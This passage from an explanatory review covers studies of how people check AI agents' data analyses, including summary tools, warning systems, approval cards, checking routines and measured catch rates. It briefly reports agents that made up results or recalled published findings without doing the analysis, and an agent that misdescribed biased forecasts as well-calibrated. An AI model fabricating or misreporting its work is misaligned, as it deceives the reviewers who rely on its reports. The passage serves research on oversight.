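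The sorting mistake accounts for the whole net gain. Xie and colleagues attribute this to how easily people could open the data table, which showed the problem. In four of the other analyses, the AI had left out a necessary step. Students got 14 of 24 judgements right on those with the graph and 14 of 24 without it. This makes sense, since the graph has a box for each operation in the code but doesn't mark missing ones. One of these analyses was supposed to list the ten employees with the highest current salaries, and the AI hadn't removed people on leave. To notice that, a student had to think of people on leave without a prompt from the display.

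Even so, ten of the twelve students reported more confidence in the results when they had the graph. One of them said that GPT's code looked polished and mostly called the right functions, and "This makes me lose caution for logical errors." His observation also applies to tidy diagrams.

The readmission error is easier to show in a graph, because the agent performed an operation it shouldn't have, and that operation would have a box. But the small picture of the table would shrink by only a tenth, which is easy to miss. Some of the more skilled students said they would rather see the table's dimensions as numbers, and for an exclusion they are surely right. A graph can also hide what happens inside a box. WaitGPT labelled any custom function "lambda function", so a reviewer would have had to read the code to find an exclusion written that way.

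WaitGPT dates from 2024, and the longest script in its test had 47 lines. A newer system, BobFlow, by Bai, Huang and Li, also uses a graph. People and agents work on an analysis together in BobFlow, with a dataflow graph in place of a script.

### Summaries in layers

The log of a longer run is too big to read or draw in full. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) organises it into three layers. The top layer shows the agents' plans and their progress, the middle layer shows the actions within each plan, and the bottom layer shows the individual operations with their logs. Icons show which parts succeeded or failed. The tool is for developers who want to find out why a team of agents gave a wrong answer.

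Twelve developers each examined one failed run with DiLLS and another with only the bottom layer. The agents had been searching the web and reading files, so the runs weren't data analyses in the usual sense. Developers reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 without it, and their confidence rose from 3.42 to 4.50 on a five-point scale. They also agreed more with each other. With DiLLS, 58% of the reported failures were found by all three people who examined the run, compared with 20% without it.

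Sheng and colleagues asked for evidence for each reported failure but had no list of the true failures to check the reports against, so a longer list of reported failures may include more false alarms. The better agreement is encouraging, but people would also agree more if the tool's icons directed them all to the same wrong place.

### MUSE

Chen and colleagues adapted this idea for data science in MUSE, and then compared the two designs. MUSE is a second agent that reads the log of the first one while it works. Whenever the first agent finishes a stage, such as data cleaning, MUSE describes that stage at five levels:

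- Level 1 is the title of the stage.
- Level 2 adds a short summary of what the agent accomplished.
- Level 3 lists the steps in order.
- Level 4 adds details such as files, commands and parameters.
- Level 5 is the underlying record, with the code and its output.

A slider switches between levels. MUSE also checks every stage against 20 warning rules, 13 about data and 7 about the agent's conduct. The rules cover problems such as removing rows too broadly, merging tables without checking the result, and departing from the agent's plan. If MUSE finds concrete evidence of a problem, it attaches a warning to the stage.

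The user can ask for the reason behind a warning or choose "Revise", which offers a few possible repairs. MUSE turns the chosen repair into an instruction for the first agent, which redoes that stage and all later ones. The user can also highlight a result and ask for help verifying it. MUSE then suggests three to five checks, and the user picks one. If the check needs a script, MUSE writes and runs it without changing the agent's output.

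Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an invented sales manager whose agent deletes every row with an empty cell, much like the agent in the readmission example. A warning appears, and MUSE explains that some of the deleted sales records might still be useful. The manager picks "Keep rows with partial history" from three options. Later, he asks MUSE to verify the final model's accuracy score, and a script recalculates it and gets the same number. This shows that the agent did the arithmetic correctly, but a model built on the wrong rows would pass the same check. At the hospital, a script that recalculated the difference of 4.3 points from the 3,600 remaining patients would also confirm it.

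#### The comparison with raw logs and DiLLS

The study had fifteen participants, most without much programming experience. Five saw the agent's raw log, five used an interface modelled on DiLLS, and five used MUSE. The DiLLS group got warnings from the same detector as the MUSE group but couldn't act on them inside the interface. Everyone had 30 minutes for each of two tasks, such as predicting food delivery times or which customers would cancel a subscription. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 for some tasks and on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 for others, and participants didn't know which model they had.

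| | Raw logs | DiLLS | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26.2 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 17.0 minutes |
| Warnings shown | None | 39 | 36 |
| Warnings fixed per person | – | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.20 (probably) | 2.60 (probably) | 5.80 |

People succeeded on 90% of tasks with each structured interface and 50% with raw logs. The groups are tiny, though, and two people who failed both of their tasks account for four of the five failures with raw logs. People were significantly faster with MUSE than with raw logs, but not significantly faster than with DiLLS.

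Success here also mostly meant finishing on time. All seven failed tasks ran to the 30-minute limit, and every task finished sooner passed. The researchers inspected the finished work and counted any mistake in data preparation, modelling or evaluation as a failure. Yet 18 of the 20 tasks passed, even though the averages imply that people fixed about 4 of the 39 warnings with DiLLS and 14 of the 36 with MUSE, leaving about 57 unfixed. Either most of the warnings were harmless or the inspection missed mistakes. Chen and colleagues don't report how many warnings were correct, so we can't tell which explanation is right or work out a catch rate for either interface.

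They do report that agents rarely made simple mistakes such as syntax errors, even with the weaker model. Instead, users often got a result that looked complete but contained silent errors, such as questionable assumptions or unsuitable data processing. This fits the audits described earlier and is a reason to have warnings that don't depend on the code crashing.

#### Which warnings people acted on

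The warnings were not very well aimed at silent errors. More than half of them (56%) were for "unverified schema assumptions", which in MUSE means using a column without first checking that it exists. If the column is missing, the code will usually stop with an error anyway, and the rule doesn't cover misunderstandings of what a column means. Another 16% were for not inspecting missing data, which is closer to the hospital's problem, and 12% were for testing a model on a single split of the data.

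People acted most on warnings about how the agent had tested its model, requesting seven revisions. Warnings that required knowledge of the subject or the dataset led to two revisions and one question. Chen and colleagues conclude that users prefer warnings with a ready fix and often leave the others unresolved. The researchers had also told the agent to use a single data split, so a warning about that was almost certain to appear, and the standard fix is to repeat the test on several splits. Some of MUSE's advantage in fixing warnings may therefore come from an easy problem that the setup created.

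Even so, the difference between 2.8 and 0.8 fixes per person is large and statistically significant. The DiLLS group had to find the relevant code and open a separate editor, so it isn't surprising that they made so few fixes. A checkpoint should let the reviewer change the decision in the same place they read about it.

The kinds of warnings that people left alone are worrying for the hospital. To respond to a warning that the agent has dropped patients who have no score, a reviewer needs to know how the clinic records scores, and a button marked "fix" can't provide that knowledge. It would be more useful to send the warning to a nurse at the clinic as a question.

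#### What happened to confidence

Chen and colleagues report that MUSE had the highest average confidence, then list the three averages as "4.20 vs. 2.60 vs. 5.80". MUSE's average must be 5.80, though the order makes it look like 4.20. The other two most likely follow the order of the conditions, with 4.20 for raw logs and 2.60 for DiLLS.

If so, the people with raw logs were more confident than the DiLLS group despite failing five times as often. Perhaps the DiLLS group's warnings made them doubt results that were fine, or the people with raw logs saw too little to worry about. With five people in a group, the difference could also be chance.

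The MUSE group also gave much higher ratings for trust and for how easily they could verify results, but they used the verification feature only five times in ten tasks. Just having the button there may have reassured them.

### Following a run with many branches

MUSE presents a run as a series of stages. A longer run may follow several lines of analysis at once, and a list of stages doesn't show how those lines are related. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool designed for this case. One language model plans the analysis and hands tasks to others, which work in parallel. Each returns a summary and a set of findings, with the code and plots behind them.

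The main view is a storyline, a type of chart that follows the characters of a story from scene to scene. In AdaLens the characters are the columns of the dataset. Time runs from left to right, and the lines for different columns come together at the findings that use them. The user can open a finding to see its evidence, and can steer the run by clicking on what is in the chart:

- Focus gives more effort to a chosen finding or column.
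- Ignore keeps it out of later plans unless the main question needs it.
- Elaborate asks for a deeper explanation of one finding.
- Create, Launch, Pause, Modify and Terminate control a single line of analysis while the others continue.

In one case study, an analyst had Twitter data with an unexplained column called "hot_degree". AdaLens proposed two plans to find related columns. He paused both, ended the one about categories and yes/no variables, and let the one about numbers run. It identified three columns, the counts of a user's posts, media items and followers. He then added his own plan to model "hot_degree" from those three, and the resulting formula accounted for about 95% of its variation.

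This is a good way to choose between directions, because the analyst could see what he was giving up when he ended a branch. An exclusion would be harder to spot. Deleting 400 patients leaves every column in place, so the lines in the storyline would look much the same, and the reviewer would have to open the code behind a finding to discover the deletion. The chart could also make a false finding more prominent, because it draws larger symbols for findings with higher importance scores. The score depends partly on statistical significance and on how interesting a language model rates the finding, so the false 4.3-point benefit would probably get a larger symbol than the true result, which is smaller and not significant.

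Twelve students tried AdaLens on school performance data, with 15 minutes for set tasks and 10 to explore. Nine completed the tasks with only the written instructions. The tool averaged 87.08 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey on ease of use in which a score above 84.1 earns the top grade. All twelve thought it would suit long analyses better than a chat window would. An expert in the first case study was less sure about very long runs, where related results can be far apart and "it becomes easy to get lost in the middle".

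Liu and colleagues didn't include a second interface for comparison or plant any errors. The score of 87.08 shows that students liked the tool and could operate it, but not that they would have noticed a faulty analysis. Several of them said that seeing the process increased their trust or confidence. That helps only when the result is right, because someone who trusts a wrong result more will check it less. Ratings of usability, confidence and trust therefore can't replace a catch rate. Of the tools described here, only WaitGPT was tested on a known set of right and wrong analyses. In that test, the catch rate rose by three judgements in 36, while ten of twelve people became more confident.

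### Showing the options the agent did not take

All of these displays show what the agent did. The students who missed the employees on leave needed to think of something the agent hadn't done, and people seldom do this unaided. In *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), 48 people looked at an agent's answer to a data analysis question. When asked what they would try next, hardly any of them suggested a specific alternative to the agent's choices.

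The experiment compared showing one analysis with showing several. Participants first gave their own estimate, then saw the agent's work, then estimated again. The single analysis was a defensible one that happened to give an extreme result. The researchers measured how far people moved towards it with a quantity called the weight of advice:

$$w = \frac{\text{second estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{agent's result} - \text{first estimate}}$$

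If a hospital manager expects the calls to make no difference, then sees the agent's estimate of −4.3 and revises her own to −3.0, $w$ is about 0.7. It would be 0 if she ignored the agent and 1 if she adopted its estimate.

People gave the extreme result less weight when they also saw other analyses, and their second estimates were closer to the median of all the defensible analyses. They found the display more demanding but also reported slightly more of the mental effort that helps with understanding. Showing nine analyses had little advantage over showing a sample of three. So a checkpoint probably needs only a few alternatives, which saves space and the reviewer's attention.

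Moving towards the median is sensible when all of the options are defensible, but it doesn't help when most of them share an error. In the ranking table for the readmission example, the agent's analysis and four of the five alternatives leave out the patients with no score, so the median result of −4.3 is wrong. A reviewer who went with the majority would approve the error. In a related example from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a teacher asks an agent for the price of an aquarium trip. The agent assumes that the children live in the state and finds the price for residents. The teacher needs to see that residence affects the price so that she can tell the agent where the children live.

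An interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions beside the agent's answer, with a short explanation of each. Icons mark every requirement as completed, contradicted or unknown. "Unknown" is the most useful label for a reviewer, because it marks what the agent can't find out but a person may be able to.

### An approval card for the readmission example

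Chen and colleagues suggest that agents should ask before high-impact steps such as removing records. They add that a question without context could shift responsibility to someone who knows too little to answer it. The question should come with the reason for the step, the data it affects and its likely influence on later results. The card below gives this information for the hospital, along with the group counts that a graph or summary can leave out and a question that the clinic's staff can answer.

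Ordinary code should fill in the counts and results by comparing the tables before and after the step, because a language model's description of its own work can be wrong. The agent can write the rest. All the figures are invented and come from the example.

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | Removed every patient with no severity score while preparing the data |
| Why | The cleaning step deletes rows with an empty cell. The comparison of readmissions does not use the score. |
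| Patients removed | Called: 280 of 2,000 (14%). Not called: 120 of 2,000 (6%). |
| Readmission rate of those removed | Called: 112 of 280 (40%). Not called: 48 of 120 (40%). |
| Readmission rate of those who remain | Called: 248 of 1,720 (14.4%). Not called: 352 of 1,880 (18.7%). |
| Warning sign | The hospital drew lots, so both groups should have similar shares of patients with no score. Chance would almost never produce a gap this large. |
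| What the agent does not know | When the hospital records the score, and why some patients have none |
| What would make the choice wrong | The hospital records the score after discharge, and the calls affect which patients get one |
| Question for the reviewer | At what point does a patient get a severity score, and who tends to miss out? |
| Option A: remove these patients (current choice) | Difference of −4.3 points (−6.7 to −1.9) |
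| Option B: keep them | Difference of −2.0 points (−4.4 to +0.4) |
| Option C: keep them and estimate their scores | Same as B, because the comparison does not use the score |
| Evidence | Links to the line of code, the list of removed patients and the script that produced each result |
| Answer | Approve A, change to B or C, reject, or ask a question |

The software can hide the three results until the reviewer has answered the question about the score, so that a preference for one result doesn't decide the answer. A careful reader could still work out from the readmission rates which option makes the calls look best, but hiding those rates too would remove some of the best evidence that the missing patients are unusual. The card also leaves out any argument for option A, because an agent's arguments can sway the person who is supposed to be checking its work.

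The options on the card should take effect as soon as the reviewer picks one, like the editable assumptions in the tools that Kazemitabaar and colleagues built. A nurse who knows how the clinic works can then answer the question without reading any code. She can reply that the scores come from the clinic visit that frail patients often miss and select option B, and the agent reruns the comparison with all 4,000 patients.

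## How analysts check an AI's analysis

Unlike a nurse, who can answer the question on that card from memory, an analyst who has to judge a whole analysis must first decide whether to look at the agent's explanation, its code, the original data or the result. Gu and colleagues, whose hypothetical online seller appears in the first section, studied how people make this choice by watching 22 employees of a large software company check analyses that an AI had finished.

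### Ten tasks from Code Interpreter

The participants included program managers, software engineers and a data scientist. All had experience with data analysis, but 13 were at most somewhat comfortable with programming. They had to imagine that an intern had given a dataset and a question to an AI assistant and wasn't sure whether to believe the answer. Each participant judged one to four such answers in a session of about an hour.

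The answers were real output from Code Interpreter, a 2023 OpenAI tool that let ChatGPT write and run code. To find realistic mistakes, Gu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 660 questions that data scientists had written, then gave 50 of the questions it got wrong to Code Interpreter, which failed on 22. Eight of the ten tasks in the study contained an error.

The interface showed the AI's explanation, with buttons that revealed the code and the intermediate tables. A side panel held the original data, which participants could sort and filter, and a small chart of every column. They also had a fuller statement of the goal than the AI had received, but they couldn't send the AI another prompt.

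### Reading the procedure, then the data

Gu and colleagues distinguish two ways of checking. In procedure-oriented checking, the analyst follows the explanation and the code to see what the AI did, perhaps glancing at a table to confirm a step. In data-oriented checking, the analyst works mainly in the tables to see whether the data make sense, and uses the code to trace where a number came from.

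The researchers recorded 52 workflows, one for each person on each task, and 39 of these were on faulty analyses. In 41 of the 52, people began with the procedure. They often turned to the data only after noticing a possible problem. On 31 occasions, someone had noticed a possible problem but not yet reached a verdict, and on 17 of those they then examined the data. One participant saw that the AI's list of Nivea products did not account for the Nivea Men brand, so they filtered the original table by brand and looked up individual products.

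People can find errors by reading the AI's explanation of its procedure. Two people saw from the explanation alone that the AI had done the steps of a flight analysis in the wrong order. In a task about hotel rankings, the AI wrote that it was "assuming" a column called 2021 held that year's rank, but the column did not. People tended to notice errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions like this, so an agent should list its assumptions at every checkpoint.

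Participants didn't need to know Python to follow the code. One who had never used it worked out the steps in SQL, a language for querying databases, and compared them with the AI's explanation and code comments. But another, who only partly understood the code, couldn't tell whether the AI had produced the intermediate tables correctly, and so didn't trust those either.

### Five units or two products

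The answer to the online seller's November question was a count of units instead of distinct products, a mistake that a reader of the procedure can miss. Each row of the data is one order, with a date, a product code, a quantity and a status. Filtering for November and returned orders leaves two rows. The example doesn't give their quantities, so suppose they are 3 and 2.

| What the answer counts | Calculation | Result |
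|---|---|---|
| Units | Add up the quantities | 5 |
| Orders | Count the rows | 2 |
| Distinct products | Count the different product codes | 2 |

The AI filters and adds correctly, and 5 is the correct number of units. A reader who checks each step of the explanation against the code will therefore find no error. The mistake is that the AI counted units instead of distinct products. A reviewer who counts the rows gets the right answer, 2, but only because each row happens to be for a different product. Two orders for the same product would also leave two rows, and the answer would then be 1.

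Four participants checked a real analysis with this error. Two noticed an issue and two did not. One who did not, P15, was a program manager with ten years' experience who was used to very large spreadsheets. P15 went through the original data by hand, but relied on the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like. The result table matched that expectation, so P15 accepted it. A match was almost certain, because the expectation and the table both came from the same misreading of the question.

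P17, a software engineer, made a similar mistake on a task that involved finding the city with the most incoming flights and counting each airline's flights there with one week left until departure. The AI applied the filters in the wrong order and counted booking rows instead of distinct flight codes. P17 doubted the result at first, then compared the explanation and code with the data and decided that it "looked more or less correct". Another participant on the same task thought that 2,800 flights "felt like a lot" for a day and looked for the reason. That expectation came from general knowledge, so the AI's mistake couldn't affect it.

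P15 and P17 both looked at data, so telling reviewers to look at the data isn't enough. Reviewers also need an expectation that doesn't come from the AI. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when people checked facts that an AI had extracted from articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. People who had an AI-written explanation of each fact were less likely to notice the wrong ones than people who had the article. Three relevant passages from the article worked about as well as the full text. The researchers had told the model to justify its answers, so a neutral explanation might do less harm.

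*Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) reports nine cases in which a human reviewer passed a business analytics agent's output, then reclassified it as a failure after an automatic check had flagged it. In four of these, the agent called a set of forecasts "well-calibrated" although its own figures showed a consistent bias. The reviewer didn't know how to read the metric and accepted the agent's interpretation.

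As a simple precaution, the reviewer can write down a rough answer, or at least a plausible range, before opening the agent's explanation. For the November question, they would also write down what the answer should count.

### How many errors the analysts found

Gu and colleagues don't report how many errors people caught, and it isn't possible to work this out from their appendix. It describes each workflow as a sequence of labels, such as "notice" when someone spots a possible issue. The last label, "confirm", covers both verdicts, so a person who correctly rejected an analysis and one who wrongly accepted it get the same label. Participants also gave their verdict in a survey after each task, but the paper doesn't give the totals. The labels do at least allow this count:

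| | Faulty analyses | Sound analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Participant noticed an issue | 28 | 6 |
| No issue noticed | 11 | 7 |
| **Total** | **39** | **13** |

Some of the 28 people may have noticed something other than the real error, or decided that the AI was right after all, so 72% isn't a catch rate. For the same reason, the six issues in sound analyses aren't necessarily false alarms. Most of the 11 workflows with no issue are probably misses.

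The conditions favoured the participants. The tutorial included a deliberate error to make them watchful, and three quarters of the analyses they then checked were faulty. A reviewer who sees one error in 50 analyses will probably look less carefully. In other ways the task was harder than usual, because participants were checking answers to someone else's question on data they had never seen. The tasks covered only filtering, merging and summarising data, with no statistical models. Code Interpreter is now three years old, so a current agent may make a different mix of errors.

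### Scientists checking their own data

*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, a newer study, covers some of these gaps. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists who study cells in images of tissue. Each spent about an hour analysing their own data with Claude Science, an Anthropic system that runs on much newer models. They could send it as many requests as they liked.

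These scientists relied mostly on images. The researchers counted 101 moments when someone consulted an image to assess the agent's work, compared with 50 for the agent's explanations and 31 for its code. All ten scientists said an explanation and code wouldn't be enough for them to trust a result they couldn't see. Brief glances (104) outnumbered close inspections (75). The reliance on images is much closer to data-oriented checking, though it may only reflect a field where the data are pictures.

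Knowing the data helped scientists check the agent's work. One suspected a mistake in how the agent had removed background signal, and compared its output with the original image and with their own earlier result. The agent's output turned out to be right. Another scientist corrected the agent's input after remembering which marker the third channel of an image showed.

But expertise can also lead a reviewer to excuse a wrong result. In one case, the agent picked an unsuitable method for outlining cells in a tissue and flagged some unusually large cells. A scientist labelled U4 attributed their size to the tissue, saying "these are just big cells". Afterwards, U4 named large cells as a reason to question a result. Reviewers who write down warning signs beforehand may find them harder to explain away.

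Checking also took effort. U4 wanted to see the agent's outlines in a familiar image viewer, and took 24 minutes from the first failed attempt to get it working. Hugie and colleagues didn't assess whether the analyses were correct, so their study also doesn't measure how often analysts caught the agent's errors.

### A checking routine

Gu and colleagues recommend quick checks, such as adding up a few rows by hand, looking at the distribution of a column, or comparing some results with the original data. They warn that reasonable-looking patterns can hide problems. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that earlier studies had mixed findings on inspecting data by eye, which helped some people find mistakes and made others overconfident in wrong results. Choosing in advance what to compute for each type of decision is safer.

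The routine below combines these observations with errors that researchers have found in agents' work. Nobody has tested it as a whole. The analyst first finds the reported number in the code's output, because in Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs some agents made up all their results and others recalled published findings instead of analysing the data.

| Decision | Settle before reading the agent's account | Then compute |
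|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | Whom or what the question covers | Rows dropped at each step, separately for each group |
| Joins | How many rows the merged table should have | Rows and distinct patients before and after |
| Transformations | The unit, the plausible range, and what a zero or a blank means | Minimum, maximum, and number of zeros and blanks |
| Aggregation | What one row stands for, and what the answer counts | One group's result, by hand from the original rows |
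| Model | Which comparison the question asks for | The result under one or two alternatives, and a check of the model's assumptions |

Exclusions deserve the most attention. In the audit by Yan and colleagues, the most frequent silent error was using the wrong scope or selection of data, which affected 17.6% of the results the agent delivered. Yan and colleagues then built a system that checks an agent's operations against recorded facts about the data. Errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of results, but errors of scope or selection fell only to 15.6%. Software usually can't determine which patients a hospital means to include, though it can detect a merge that has no matching rule.

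A reviewer should look for missing exclusions as well as unwanted ones. One of Gu and colleagues' participants found a missing exclusion by reading the answer, a list of Bollywood films that included *Jurassic World*. To check a filter, the reviewer needs a complete list of the values in the column. If a country column contains "USA", a filter for "United States" finds nothing, and a preview of the first few rows can't prove that a value is absent. Even trusted code can contain exclusions that nobody mentioned. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a test question for agents about protein-coding genes. The official solution also filtered the genes by how active they were, which the question didn't ask for.

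**Joins.** Suppose the hospital's agent merges the call list with the list of 4,000 admitted patients. If some patients are on the call list twice, the merged table will have more than 4,000 rows. If the merge keeps only patients on both lists, it drops the whole comparison group. The row count can also stay at 4,000 by accident if the merge loses 50 patients and duplicates 50 others, so the reviewer should count distinct patients as well as rows.

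A surprising row count is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove an error. One participant in Gu and colleagues' study thought a merged table of actors and directors had the wrong number of rows, but the analysis was sound. A correct merge can multiply rows, since a film with ten actors and two directors gives 20 actor-director pairs.

**Transformations.** The range of a column often reveals a wrong unit or a placeholder. An age of 430 may be in months, and a severity score of 0 could mean a mild case or a missing score. In the Bollywood task, the AI mentioned that some budgets were faulty but didn't deal with them. Return on investment divides by the budget, so a film whose recorded budget is far too low goes to the top of the ranking. A column's type can also cause errors. In the tutorial, the AI sorted age ranges as text, which puts "11-15" before "6-10".

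**Aggregation.** In both the November question and the flights example, the AI added up or counted the wrong thing. Percentages need particular care. A finance manager in Gu and colleagues' study wanted to see whether the percentages in a table of shows by language and genre added up to 100, and said that this would give them confidence. The percentages did add up to 100 across the languages within each genre, but the task called for them to add up across the genres within each language. The study's record doesn't show the finance manager noticing a problem. A better check is to pick one cell and work out what its denominator should be.

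**Model choice.** An error might be a statistical model that treats repeated stays by the same patient as unrelated. To choose between defensible models, the reviewer needs the results of each and a list of the covariates. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* describes a question that called for a comparison of disease and control samples. The official solution also adjusted for sex, which may well be a good idea, but the person who asked should know about it.

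Analysts can also check whether the agent would report an effect even if the data contained none. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) presents a test that compares an agent's conclusions on real data with its conclusions on noise. Only five of the 11 datasets, including the soccer data, passed both parts of the test. On the other six, the agent's "yes" wasn't good evidence of a real effect.

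A test like this would miss the readmission error. Suppose the hospital shuffles the labels "called" and "not called" at random and has the agent repeat its analysis. Dropping the patients with no score would no longer favour either group, so the difference would be close to zero. The original −4.3 points would clearly stand out from the shuffled results, even though the exclusion produced more than half of it. The test can show a pattern in the data, but the reviewer still has to find its cause.

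### When analysts welcome a suggestion

The routine is for finished analyses. An agent can also raise alternatives while a person is still working, and the timing of these suggestions makes a large difference. Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied this in *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?* (2023) with a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a hidden person operates what participants believe is software. Thirteen analysts with strong skills in statistics and programming worked on the soccer referee question for about 75 minutes. A researcher in another room watched their screens and sent suggestions, some prepared in advance and some written with ChatGPT.

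Execution suggestions helped analysts do what they had already decided to do, for example by supplying code to calculate body mass index. All 13 analysts liked these, and complained only when one came too late or didn't fit their intention. Planning suggestions were about the decisions themselves, such as whether to adjust for a player's age or how to combine two raters' scores for skin tone. Twelve of the 13 said these gave them ideas they hadn't considered. Analysts used 47 of the 91 planning suggestions that they could have built into their analyses.

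Planning suggestions took more thought, and analysts ignored them when they were busy with something else. Nine analysts said that suggestions they had found unhelpful would have been useful at a different time. Analysts were more open to ideas close to their current step. One who was already working on statistical models immediately took up a suggestion to convert birthdays into ages. An agent should therefore wait until the analyst finishes a step before asking about an alternative, unless the next step would make the decision hard to undo.

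Many of the suggestions for the soccer data were defensible, so taking up about half of them is neither good nor bad in itself. The researchers didn't assess whether the suggestions improved the analyses, but they saw some people accept suggestions without much thought. One analyst said the assistant had turned them into a "clicking machine", and admitted finding a suggestion very convincing while lacking the statistical knowledge to judge it.

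## How many errors reviewers catch

By the earlier calculation of a checkpoint's value, a 15-minute review is worthwhile if reviewers catch at least 6.25% of errors. Watching analysts work can't show whether real reviewers reach that rate, and the workflows that Gu and colleagues recorded don't include a catch rate. To measure one, researchers need to know where the errors are before the review starts.

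To measure how many errors reviewers catch, researchers usually plant errors or collect work in which they have already found some. Asking experts to find the errors afterwards is less reliable because they may disagree. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics looked for major errors in 40 analyses by AI agents, with three reviewers per analysis. Their agreement was only 0.30, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A catch rate based on one expert's list of errors could therefore be quite different from one based on another's.

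### Business users and an AI's analyses

The person who signs off an agent's analysis may well be the manager who asked for it. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested ten people in roughly that position. All ten worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least monthly, but had no professional experience in programming or data science. Each reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of data from a hypothetical TV company.

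Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from 2024, had written and run the code, then explained its methods and results in ordinary language. Participants saw only the explanation, which Virk and Liu had corrected wherever it didn't match the code. The remaining flaws were therefore in the approach, and a reader could in principle find them in the text.

A highlighted note on each task warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and that some could be difficult to notice. They had to restate the AI's method in their own words before judging it, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay. Even so, participants caught no flaw consistently. Many flaws were reported by just one person, and every participant missed some that could have led to a bad business decision.

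| What the AI had to do | What was wrong | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the gain in sales from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | It tried only $1,000 | 5 of 10 |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | It ignored holidays and seasons | A minority |
| Add variables that help to predict sales | It left out useful ones | Nobody |
| Choose the settings that maximise sales | It kept each setting within its past range | Nobody |

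Participants spotted incorrect logic more readily than missing steps. A lack of technical knowledge explains only part of this, since anyone in marketing knows that holidays affect sales. They seem to have had trouble applying what they knew to a text about statistics. Some discussed the method only in general terms. One marketing associate approved a comparison of two models because it seemed productive, although the AI had reported the better model's accuracy as a mean squared error of about 133,936,095, which most managers can't interpret.

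The last row of the table is questionable. Virk and Liu count the restriction as a flaw because spending more on advertising than ever before is an obvious strategy. But the task asked for "reasonable ranges", and the model's 27 weeks of data provide no evidence about what happens outside the range they cover. A careful analyst could defend staying inside that range, so the ten people who accepted the restriction may not have missed an error. A much clearer mistake in the AI's plan for the same task was adjusting a competitor's online advertising, which the company can't control.

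### Separating the steps and adding alternatives

Virk and Liu suspected that people overlooked decisions because the decisions were hard to spot in paragraphs, or because they couldn't think of other options. They recruited 18 more people for a second survey with new AI responses, which explained each step under its own heading. Half of the responses each participant saw also listed two alternatives for each step, such as another measure of accuracy.

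When the steps were separate, 8 of 9 people noticed that the AI had tried only one price, but only 4 of 9 did when alternatives were added. On four other tasks, however, people reported the most flaws when they had the alternatives.

None of this is strong evidence. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.13 for 8 of 9 against 4 of 9, so chance could easily produce the difference. The price flaw was also the only one where separating the steps made a substantial difference, and when a study tracks many flaws, at least one will usually show a large gap. The comparison with the first survey's 5 of 10 is even weaker, because both the people and the AI's responses had changed.

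The mixed results for alternatives may reflect differences between reviewers rather than between formats. Reviewers did better with alternatives on tasks 1, 3, 5 and 7, and better with separate steps alone on tasks 2, 4 and 8. Each participant alternated between the two formats. If they switched after every task, half of them saw alternatives on all the odd-numbered tasks and the other half on all the even-numbered ones. If the first half happened to contain better reviewers, alternatives would seem to help on odd tasks and hurt on even ones, which is the pattern Virk and Liu found. They also report that people differed a lot in how well they judged the alternatives, for reasons unrelated to experience or time spent.

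Separating the steps takes almost no effort, so a checkpoint may as well do it. Several of the alternatives in this study were technical, and two participants complained about that. A sales manager, for example, would find it hard to choose between mean squared error and mean absolute error.

### Errors planted in an agent's paper

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test with a newer system. The researchers' agent had written a paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations. They planted 36 errors in it, each misrepresenting something in the agent's code or logs, and gave eight people an hour to find them. Four had the paper and the code but weren't allowed AI tools. The other four could also question an audit agent, a separate AI system that could read a saved record of every step but not change it.

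| | Paper and code | Audit agent as well |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Catch rate, out of 36 | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four people without the audit agent found one planted error between them. Queen and colleagues report that the agent raised the number of errors found 14-fold, but that ratio would have been halved if the group without the agent had found one more. That group's detection rate is far below the 6.25% at which the example checkpoint breaks even, and the rate for the group with the agent is slightly above it.

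Both rates probably understate what people can do at a checkpoint. Reviewers had an hour to find 36 errors, which leaves 100 seconds for each, including the time to read the paper. Some of the findings that matched no planted error may also have been correct, because the agent may have made mistakes of its own.

The second group had two advantages, an AI assistant and a full record of the research, and the comparison can't separate them. Another of Queen and colleagues' experiments suggests that the record matters a great deal, at least to a reader that can get through it. They gave an AI auditor 50 claims from the agent's report on a different project, after altering 25 of them to make the results look better. Its F1 score was 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with the report alone. (F1 combines the share of altered claims that the auditor found with the share of its accusations that were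 right, and 1 is perfect.)

All of these errors contradicted the record, so comparing the paper with the record could reveal them. Neither that comparison nor a recalculation by MUSE would reveal the readmission error. An audit agent could tell the hospital how many patients the code dropped, but probably only if someone thought to ask. Reviewers also have to check the auditor. In one session, the auditor claimed there was a statistical error, then withdrew the claim after the participant pointed to a figure in the paper.

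### Experts reading manuscripts

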